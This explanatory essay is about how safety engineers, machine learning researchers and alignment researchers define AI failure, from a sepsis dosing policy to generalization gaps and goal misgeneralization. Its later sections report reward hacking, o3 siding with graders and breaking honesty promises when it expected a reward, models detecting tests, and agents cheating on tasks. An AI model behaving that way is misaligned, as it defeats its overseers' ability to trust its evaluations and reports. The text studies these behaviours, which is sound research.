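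Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) rebuilt this system in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Their policy received 47 facts about a patient and chose among 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses. It earned 15 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 15 if not, with smaller rewards for signs of improvement during treatment. The reward had no term for how quickly the dose changed.

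Doctors change vasopressor doses gradually, because a common one, norepinephrine, acts within minutes. A sudden rise can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a sudden drop can make blood pressure collapse. The researchers therefore counted patients whose dose jumped in one step between zero and the highest level, about 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. They used the records of 2,160 patients whom they had kept out of training. The doctors had made such a jump for 57 of them, or 2.6%. The policy recommended one for 756, or 35%. (No patient received the policy's doses.)

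Following the safety engineer's procedure, McDermid and Jia named the hazard "sudden change in vasopressor dosage". From it they derived a safety requirement for the policy: changes of more than 0.75 between steps should become rarer, "closer to clinician policy". Next they looked for causes. The policy could not take the size of a dose change into account, because its inputs did not include the difference from the previous dose. Its training objective did not discourage large changes either. Jia and colleagues added the missing input and put a penalty in the loss:

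loss = prediction error + λ₁ × max(|Q| − 20, 0) + λ₂ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

Q is the network's estimate of future reward. The middle term, which the 2017 system already had, penalizes extreme estimates. The last term is new and applies only to changes larger than 0.75. The two λs set how much each penalty counts.

| | Doctors | Original policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a sudden major change | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.87%) |
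| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value (higher is better) | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

Retraining reduced the number of patients with sudden changes by 77.5%, but it also cut the policy's estimated advantage over the doctors by about three-quarters. That estimate comes from a model fitted to past records, so it is weak evidence about how real patients would do.

The retrained policy still recommended sudden changes for three times as many patients as the doctors did. McDermid and Jia judged that it met the requirement, which asked only for "closer" and set no number. The threshold also excludes some large changes. A jump from the lowest vasopressor dose above zero, about 0.04, to 0.786 is a change of 0.746. This is almost as large as a jump from zero, but neither the penalty nor the count includes it. Jia and colleagues report that the recommendations became much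 smoother overall, so the policy probably did not just switch to these slightly smaller jumps, but the count alone could not rule that out.

The researchers made both changes at once, so it is also unclear which one produced the result. A single training step usually doesn't change the recommended dose, so the penalty as printed doesn't change either. The extra input may therefore have mattered more than the formula suggests.

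McDermid and Jia use the case to present a model with three layers, which they call an "AI sandwich".

- **System safety** is at the top. Safety engineers and doctors identify hazards, derive requirements and assemble the safety case.
- **AI/ML safety** is in the middle. Machine learning specialists choose the data, inputs and objective, and show that the trained model meets the requirements.
- **Safety-critical software engineering** is at the bottom. Software specialists check the code itself, in this case with a program called Pylint that finds likely errors.

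Each layer can contribute to the hazard. Analysts may miss a safety constraint, developers may fail to build it into the model, or a bug may make the code behave unpredictably. Work also moves back and forth between the top two layers. Here, tests of the trained policy revealed the jumps, which led to a new requirement and then to retraining. Each group can record what it knows in the layered model, and machine learning specialists can use the derived requirement to see what to change without having to become safety engineers.

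The case demonstrates a method, but it covers only one hazard and a small network from years ago, so it doesn't show how well current AI would treat sepsis. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, most of the evidence in this area still comes from past records, and unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

How safe an AI system looks can depend heavily on which hazards are counted. In a follow-up study, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined a related system, the AI Clinician, for four other hazards, such as leaving low blood pressure untreated. Doctors took one of the four hazardous actions at 2.2% of 984,269 decision points, compared with 2.0% for the original system and 1.9% for a retrained version. By this measure, both versions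 were slightly safer than the doctors, whereas counting sudden dose changes had made a similar system look far more dangerous. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have had reasons that the records don't show. That seems likely, since doctors gave little or no treatment in more than half of the cases of very low blood pressure.

Later benchmarks also address the concern with vasopressors. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) warns that a policy based only on the patient's current state may change doses abruptly. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds explicit costs for four dangers, including high blood pressure from too much vasopressor.

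### The same system as a control problem

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) describes how a model's dose recommendation reaches a patient. A doctor first decides on a dose, then sees the recommendation and makes a final decision, and a nurse gives the drug. Retraining the model changes only one part of this process. Using guidewords such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect", a team of two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant identified six hazards. For one of them, a sudden change of dose, they found 19 possible causes, only five of which lay in the design or training of the model. The others included a kinked intravenous line, a nurse's calculation error, data from the wrong patient, and a doctor accepting a bad recommendation because they trusted the system too much.

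Jia and colleagues' workflow contains what an analyst would need to apply STPA, though they did not use the method themselves. The loss to prevent is death or injury from treatment. The patient's circulation is the controlled process, and the doctor is its main controller, acting through the nurse and the pump. The learned policy is a second controller, whose control action is a recommendation to the doctor. Both controllers receive blood pressure readings and laboratory results as feedback. The analyst would then go through the ways a recommendation could be unsafe.

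| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The policy does not recommend the drug | A patient with dangerously low blood pressure gets no vasopressor |
| The policy recommends the drug | A patient who has been receiving none gets the highest dose at once |
| The timing is wrong | The recommendation relies on old readings and arrives after the patient has recovered |
| The treatment ends too soon or lasts too long | The recommended dose drops to zero in one step, or stays high after blood pressure has risen |

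For each of these, the analyst would look for explanations in the control loop. In the second example, the policy's representation of the patient did not include the change in dose. The doctor might also miss the change if the screen showed the new dose without the old one. This suggests repairs outside the model, such as displaying the size of the change or having the pump block a large change until a second person confirms it. These repairs would also catch some of the sudden changes that the retrained policy still recommends.

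The 2021 study already covers much of this, listing infusion pump alarms and nurses who question an order among its safeguards. An analyst using STPA would pay more attention to feedback, such as how soon a new blood pressure reading reaches the policy after a dose change, and would include higher-level controllers, such as the managers who decide when to retrain the policy. The drawback is that an analyst can always draw a bigger diagram, so someone has to decide where to stop.

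### Where the framing falls short

A safety case covers a specific use and setting, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Even simple components are hard to assess out of context. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric car motor that might drive each wheel separately or only the rear axle. They say that analyzing every possible arrangement was harder than analyzing a real one. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

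Khlaaf replies that assessors should evaluate a general model for one application at a time, not for every task at once. Aviation regulators likewise certify particular aircraft designs. She proposes giving AI systems an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. For each application, assessors would consider who uses the system or is affected by it, where in the system a problem could arise, which protected groups it could harm, and which assets are at stake. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier that may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data underrepresent some groups.

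This would work well for a hospital that buys a model to summarize patient notes. It would be less useful to the company that trained the model, because customers may use the model in ways that nobody assessed. As with the car and the fog, a written limit protects people only if something enforces it. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihoods to future research, and without them her assessors can list hazards but cannot properly rank their risks.

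Some dangers do not depend on one application, such as a model's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. For these, McDermid and colleagues suggest a different precedent. Aircraft engineers treat a few events with far-reaching consequences separately, such as an engine breaking apart and cutting fuel and power lines. Dangerous general capabilities might be treated similarly, though they say the methods still need to be developed.

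Hazard analysis also needs people who can name what might go wrong. In the sepsis case, doctors already knew that abrupt dose changes were dangerous. But a learned policy might combine treatments in a way no doctor has tried and harm patients through an effect no doctor has seen. Guidewords make the search for hazards more systematic, but *Safety* acknowledges that no technique can guarantee a complete list.

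McDermid and Jia wrote in 2020 that the gap between standards and technology was arguably growing. The new standards then mostly set requirements for what surrounds the learned component, and did not make clear what evidence would show that a system met them. Safety integrity levels were also hard to apply, because nobody knew how to rank methods of preparing data or training models by how much they reduce risk. Five years later, McDermid and colleagues still reported that safety practice was "proving hard to adapt at sufficient pace".

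Traditional safety engineering also concentrated on physical harm, which excludes the hiring tool that marks women down. Many of its practitioners now define harm more widely. Khlaaf's severity scale includes manipulation and discrimination that may lead to physical or mental injury, *Safety* mentions stress and political polarization, and INCOSE's slides count any undesired and unplanned loss, even a delayed product launch. The wider definitions let engineers apply the same procedure to more kinds of harm, but they don't specify how much of each harm is acceptable. A hospital can compare a dosing system's record with its doctors' record, but there is no similar baseline for how much polarization a video site may cause. And if a delayed launch counts as a loss, a company could weigh it against an injury, a trade that safety engineers usually try to prevent.

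The framing is least useful when a component may behave differently in tests than in use. A valve works on the test bench much as it does in service, and engineers can allow for known differences such as temperature. Safety cases depend heavily on this similarity. If a model detects signs of a test and changes its behavior in response, its good results are weak evidence of how it will act in use, and more tests of the same kind will not help. McDermid and colleagues touch on this in discussing a proposal to use one AI system to assure the safety of another. They consider this approach especially prone to shared failures, particularly if the model has learned to "game" its evaluation, but they offer no way to find out whether it has.

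A safety engineer could answer that the gas tank needs a relief valve whatever its walls are made of. Similarly, if the pump refuses any large change of dose, it does not matter why the model recommended one. This answer is good when engineers can describe the dangerous action in advance and the model cannot influence the safeguard, but weaker for an AI agent that writes software, perhaps including the software that enforces its own limits.

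## What do machine learning researchers mean by an AI failure, and what does that leave out?

If a pedestrian detector passes its tests and then misses people on the road, a machine learning researcher usually concludes that it failed to generalize. Failure to generalize has an exact mathematical definition, unlike a missing requirement or an uncontrolled hazard.

### Loss, error and the generalization gap

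Suppose each example is an input x with a correct answer y, and these pairs occur with fixed probabilities, described by a distribution P. In the simplest case, the loss ℓ(f(x), y) of a model f is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Researchers then distinguish four quantities.

- **Expected loss**, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], is the average loss over everything P could produce. Here it is the chance that the model gets a new example wrong, which nobody can observe directly.
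- **Training error**, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), is the average loss on the n training examples.
- **Test error** is the same average on examples that the developers held back.
- **The generalization gap** is the expected loss minus the training error. It measures how much worse the model does on new examples than on the ones it learned from.

*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025), like most of the field, uses "overfitting" to mean that the gap between a model's error rates on training and test data has become large. A detector that gets 2% of its training images and 5% of its test images wrong has a gap of about 3 percentage points.

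Learning theory sets limits on these differences. For a model fixed in advance and n fresh examples from P, a result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

|expected loss − measured error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, and four times as many images would halve it. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), this reasoning does not apply to training error, because the model depends on the training examples. Theorists address this by using a bound that holds for every model that training could have produced. With K possible models, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2K/δ), so a million possible models would widen the margin to 3.0 points. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes a bound of this type and explains that such results are usually called "probably approximately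 correct" (PAC) because the guarantee holds only with high probability and some error may remain.

For a large neural network, this formula gives a useless answer. A network with 25 million internal numbers of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 400 million possible settings. With a million training images, the formula would allow a gap of about 12, but the gap can never exceed 1. Theorists have other bounds, but Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a bound can be valid and still numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly. In practice, researchers mostly rely on test error.

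All of these guarantees assume that new inputs come from P. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2025) points out that a system's error can be arbitrarily large if the system operates mainly where its training data are sparse.

### Two models and a million frames

For example, a test set might contain 1,000,000 frames of driving video, of which 100 show a rare hazard, such as a child running out between parked cars.

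| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 999,900 ordinary frames | 9,999 (1%) | 11,999 (1.2%) |
| Errors on 100 hazard frames | 50 (50%) | 1 (1%) |
| All errors | 10,049 (about 1.0%) | 12,000 (about 1.2%) |

Model A has the lower average error, but it is 50 times worse on hazards. Getting every hazard wrong would add only 0.01 percentage points to a model's average error, which is less than the 0.14-point margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a test this large.

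Now suppose the car drives near a school, where one frame in ten shows a hazard. With both models unchanged, Model A's error rises to 5.9%, while Model B's stays at about 1.2%. The ranking reverses once hazards make up more than about one frame in 250.

### When the inputs change

Driving near the school is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system receives in training and those it receives in use. Another example is a change in what people ask a chatbot. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using real prompts from 2023 and 2024. They fine-tuned three small language models on prompts from particular periods, places or groups of users. They then compared each with a version trained on prompts from the setting under test, using GPT-4o to choose the better answer. Across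 192 settings, the models trained on other prompts lost 73% of these comparisons on average.

That 73% is a loss rate, not a drop in accuracy. The loss rate would be 100% if the other version's answers were always better, even slightly. The study is therefore good evidence that shift affects small models, but it provides little evidence of how much worse their answers become.

The effect of a shift is also hard to predict. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested models that work with program code. A shift in tokens, the small units of text that models read, lowered a score for finding relevant code by 30% to 41% on one Python dataset. A shift in the code's syntax lowered classification accuracy by 13% to 16% on one dataset but raised it by 1% to 2% on another. Programs meant to detect unfamiliar inputs did only slightly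 better than chance at spotting the syntax shift.

Distribution shift alone is therefore a weak explanation of a failure. The inputs a deployed model receives almost always differ from its training data in some way, and many of these differences are harmless. To explain a failure, a researcher has to find the difference that caused it and work out why the model was sensitive to that difference.

### Shortcuts

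The reason is often a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink was informative in the training images, so a model that ignored it might have scored worse. But the ink would be no help in a clinic that used the model before a doctor had examined the patient.

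Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, looked for shortcuts in 194 public models that match images with text. One of their tests, UrbanCars, uses artificial pictures of city and country cars, each against a city or country background and next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The researchers recorded each model's accuracy on whichever of the eight combinations it handled worst.

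Two of the models had accuracies of 83.0% and 83.1% on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, but 31.2% and 86.4% on their worst UrbanCars combinations. Guessing would give 50%, so the first model was probably judging the car by its surroundings. Larger models generally did better on ImageNet, but size had almost no correlation with the UrbanCars score.

Better training data seemed to help more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on their worst combination, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, but the two groups of models also differed in design. When models of the same design were compared, those trained on filtered data still did better.

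### Equal on the test, different in use

In the skin cancer example, the shortcut reduces error on the training data, so any model trained on that data would tend to learn it. D'Amour and colleagues were more concerned with cases where the data do not favor one solution. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many models with about the same test error. Those models may behave differently on other inputs, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developers get. Retraining with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices made during training) can reveal the problem.

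Their simplest example is an epidemic. At first, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. A forecaster with only early case counts can't distinguish β = 1.25 with D = 1 from β = 0.35 with D = 10, because both give a rate of 0.25 per day. But in the standard model, about 2% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 36% in the second.

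D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of an image recognition network, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. In a similar experiment with ten models for diabetic eye disease, results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training.

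The problem persists in newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes fine-tuning a speech recognition model on audiobook recordings six times, with different random seeds. The six versions' word error rates were within 0.04 points of one another on other audiobook recordings, but as much as 8.57 points apart on recordings from a different collection, Common Voice, where the version that did best on audiobooks did worst. Training on more, and more varied, audio weakened the seed's effect on how unequally the model treated groups of speakers, but did not remove it. For medical imaging models, a simulation in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another.

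D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behavior an application needs, which is close to writing down the missing requirement. Alignment researchers study a related problem, goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

### Right once or right every time

Even a single model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, because chatbots usually generate text with some randomness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as one asking how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related tasks. The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly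 four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the stricter consistency measure. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not among the five, trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 points on single tries and 29.4 points on consistency.

If errors were independent, a model right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The five models did much better because their errors were concentrated on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 97.9% when one correct answer in four was enough, so asking it again rarely helped. Most of its failures were systematic, in the safety engineers' sense, rather than random.

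Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception, and extra reasoning helped little. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

The researchers chose prompts that had made at least one earlier model fail, so the results do not show how often models get everyday questions wrong. The results also do not show that people are more consistent than models. People correctly answered 80% of the candidate prompts they tried and 91% of those the researchers kept, but the researchers had first removed prompts that fewer than 75% of people solved. They also did not ask anyone to repeat a task or try its variants.

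### Gathering data or covering scenarios

Dietterich argues that averages like the one in the driving example result from how machine learning developers work. Safety engineers divide a system's operational design domain into scenarios, identify the hazards in each, and design the system to meet an acceptable level of risk. For a truck on a freeway, he gives a limit of one death in 100 million hours. Machine learning developers have traditionally gathered as much data as they could from as many sources as possible, often using data collected for another purpose. This process does not guarantee that the data cover the conditions in which the system will be used.

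In the driving example, a random sample of 10,000 frames would contain about one hazard, too few to tell Model A from Model B. If the developers instead collected 1,000 hazard frames, Model A would fail on about 500 of them and Model B on about 10.

Dietterich would collect training data for each scenario in this way and then check how the model behaves between training examples. For two neighboring examples, x₁ and x₂, his check finds the largest value of

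|f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)]|

as α goes from 0 to 1. This is how far the model's output strays from a straight line between its outputs for the two examples. If the value is small, the model does nothing surprising in between.

He admits that current methods for calculating this may not work for large models. Also, the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, which a car's camera would not normally record, so good behavior on such an image is weak evidence about behavior on real roads.

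Dietterich also proposes monitoring for anomalies and near misses after release. If a pedestrian jumps out of a car's way, the car may record that it kept the required two meters' distance and report no problem. Detecting this near miss requires working out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put. He says no method can be guaranteed to detect every new kind of input.

### What a score leaves out

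An ordinary accuracy score gives every error the same weight. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how Educational Testing Service, which ran English exams in Britain, used voice recognition to look for people who had taken them for someone else. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began canceling visas. Wrongly accusing a student and missing a cheat count equally in such a score, but they harm different people in different ways.

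More specialized scores can also rank models differently. In a comparison of models that predict how road users will move, *ControlledShifts* (2026) reports that the model with the most accurate predicted positions had a worse collision rate than a naive baseline.

Machine learning researchers can reply that developers may weight some errors more heavily than others. In the driving example, Model B becomes the better choice once an error on a hazard frame counts as more than about 41 ordinary errors. This works if the hazard is known and appears in the data. Someone still has to choose the weight by deciding how much harm is acceptable, because it can't be derived from the data.

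Changing the training objective is less useful for cases unlike anything in the training data. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) tested several objectives that give extra weight to the worst-performing groups or the largest errors, using models that predict how drug molecules behave in the body. None clearly improved predictions for molecules beyond the range of the training set, and the paper concluded that the data were the first problem to solve.

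Another reply is that a model can output a confidence level with each prediction. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A car could slow down whenever its detector's confidence was low. But calibration can also fail under distribution shift. Two of D'Amour and colleagues' eye disease models were almost equally well calibrated on images from familiar cameras, but their calibration differed markedly on images from the new one.

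*CARE* (2026) describes a safety layer for medical summaries whose formal guarantees hold only if the documents it is used on resemble those used to set its thresholds. When the researchers applied omission thresholds set on one dataset to another, the violation rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. This is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold on other datasets.

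Researchers who account for costs and confidence levels also take the task and its labels as given. Raji and colleagues reviewed 283 AI failures from 2012 to 2021 and found that some involved products built for impossible tasks. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a system that they said could infer criminality from a person's face. If police and courts had treated people differently because of how they looked, such a model might score well at predicting who had a criminal record. The score would show only that the model had reproduced that pattern, and greater accuracy would not make the product worth having.

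Other failures happened outside the model. Idaho used a formula, built from badly flawed data, to set limits on assistance for people with disabilities. Officials who reviewed appeals said they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question its results. Amazon promoted its facial recognition service to police with confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%, but after criticism said police should use 95% or 99%. A test of the model alone would miss both problems. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces Raji and colleagues' categories and warns that people may rely too much on general-purpose AI because they misunderstand what it can do.

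Raji and colleagues also called worries about losing control of highly intelligent AI "extremely premature". That judgment is much harder to defend now, because AI has become far more capable since 2022. Their examples of misuse and misplaced trust are still relevant, since people may question a system less as it improves.

The best defense of scores is the progress they have made possible. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" in machine learning, under which researchers must justify a new method largely by beating the best previous result on a shared test. Research of this kind contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2024. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends such tests partly on the basis of rankings. A model's accuracy often changes from one dataset to another, but the order of the models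 tends to stay the same, so an imperfect test can still identify the better method.

This argument is persuasive for comparing general methods but less so for choosing a model for a particular use, as the two models that tied on ImageNet show. Researchers can also replace a misleading test with another, as Kelly and colleagues did for consistency. But they could also build a shared test for inferring criminality from faces, and scores on it might improve every year.

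## What do alignment researchers mean by an AI failure, and what does that leave out?

Alignment researchers worry most about systems that keep their abilities but use them for something nobody wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a simulated 3D world. An agent earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, which changed from game to game. During training it shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, steering around obstacles from sphere to sphere, even though it lost points at each wrong sphere and could observe its score.

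When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. A machine learning researcher could call both results failures to generalize, but a system that does the wrong thing well can do more damage than one that has stopped working. An agent that stands still or moves at random in this game usually scores 0 or 1, while the one that followed the wrong bot scored far below zero.

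### From a cleaning robot to two kinds of failure

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in 2016. The paper defined an accident as a case where a designer had some task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for that task produced harmful and unexpected results (quoted in Raji and Dobbe's 2024 critique, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*). One of its hypothetical examples, which it called reward hacking, is a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and so switches off its own vision. The paper's other topics were side effects, unsafe exploration during learning, distribution shift, and goals that are impractical to check often.

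The robot's designers chose a bad reward. Many researchers now call the result specification gaming, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues define as satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome (cited in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, 2023). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

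Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. In the sphere game, the agent gained points only for visiting the spheres in the right order, which is what its designers wanted. But during training, following the bot led to the same actions, so it earned the same reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by how well the system scores on the reward it was given. A system that games its specification does something unintended but still scores well, while one that has misgeneralized its goal scores badly because it is pursuing something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur together if developers choose an imperfect objective and the system then generalizes badly from it.

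*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind plan for AI that outperforms most skilled adults, distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. The paper calls a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, for example by giving a confident answer that it knows is wrong. If the system burns out a power line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance, it has made a mistake. The paper uses "know" so broadly that it covers even an "instinctive" bias left by training, which makes the distinction hard to apply.

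Their proposed remedies roughly match the two kinds of failure. Better oversight should help with specification gaming, because training would reward the wrong behavior less often. Working out which situations need oversight should help with goal misgeneralization, because developers can then include cases where the intended goal and a proxy lead to different actions.

### The coin at the end of the level

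Langosco and colleagues provided the best-known demonstration, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent controls a character that starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. A program generated 100,000 levels so that the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few, but in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

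After training, the agent reliably reached the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places in new levels, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, and the training levels had varied in almost everything except the coin's position, which the researchers had fixed on purpose.

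They then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages reduced it further. This is encouraging for developers who already know which two features to separate. A related experiment suggests that the variation also has to be large enough. An agent trained to find cheese in or near the upper right corner of a maze kept using the corner as its guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

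The researchers counted two outcomes to separate a wrong goal from a lack of ability. An agent that died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, counted as a capability failure. An agent that missed the coin but reached the end counted as goal misgeneralization. An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so they also calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than that, which suggests they were not completely indifferent to it.

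### A formal test for a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a mathematical version of the distinction. Let τ be a record of what a system did in one run. One explanation of τ is that the system is an agent pursuing some reward R, which may not be the intended one. Another is that it is a "device", which follows a fixed rule d connecting what it observes to what it does. The test compares how probable the record is under each explanation:

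p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible rewards

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible rules

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or rule. By this definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward in a new environment but p_agent is, on average, greater than p_device, meaning that its behavior is better explained as the pursuit of some goal than as a set of fixed reactions.

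The researchers tried this on a grid with one square as the goal. The agent explanation had a probability of 99.99% for a path that went directly to the goal's old position and 6.7% for a path that wandered at random. These are the right answers, but the researchers generated the paths with simple rules meant to imitate each kind of failure, so the test does not show that the method can diagnose a trained system. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that it is hard to choose the probabilities η for possible goals.

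The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues require that the system's behavior in the new situation fit some goal other than the intended one, and that the system could still do the intended task there, given a better prompt or a little more training. They apply this definition to Gopher, a language model. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which a user asked for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and the model asked for the unknown values. When the researchers gave it 6 + 2, Gopher asked, "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

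Making a system more capable does not necessarily prevent failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring those results. Better predictions would normally help it in unfamiliar situations, but if the scoring is biased, they make it more effective at reaching the wrong result.

### Models that side with the grader

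Language model training can contain the same ambiguity as CoinRun. In reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader scores the model's output. As long as the grader rewards the behavior developers intend, a model that does what they intend will behave identically to one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to tell the two kinds of model apart by changing what models believe about the grader.

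Researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers considered the model "reward-seeking" to the extent that each copy wrote in the style its grader supposedly preferred. They did not put these preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognize a test and give the answer that the evaluators seemed to want.

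Describing only one party's preference had not worked because models inferred from it what the other parties wanted, so the researchers described two opposing preferences instead. To check the revised method, they trained each of three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

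In another test, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version had broken its promise about as often before it was trained on the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It became much more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which means that its honesty depended heavily on what it expected to score well. If so, honest behavior on a test is weak evidence of honesty where nobody is grading.

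The study followed a single run of o3, mostly on coding tasks, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test, so it does not show that every model becomes more reward-seeking with more reinforcement learning. The researchers did find a similar effect in gpt-oss-120b. A version of that model that others had trained specifically to cheat shifted toward the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the unmodified model.

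In CoinRun, placing a few coins elsewhere during training penalized the habit of running to the right. Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training will be enough here, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will score well in any new training situation the developers add.

### How often agents cheat

Other researchers count how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, gives results for 20 models across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

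The margins of error are wide (Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%), but not wide enough to explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Current training methods evidently do not make frequent cheating inevitable, though it is impossible to tell from the rates alone what the more successful companies did differently.

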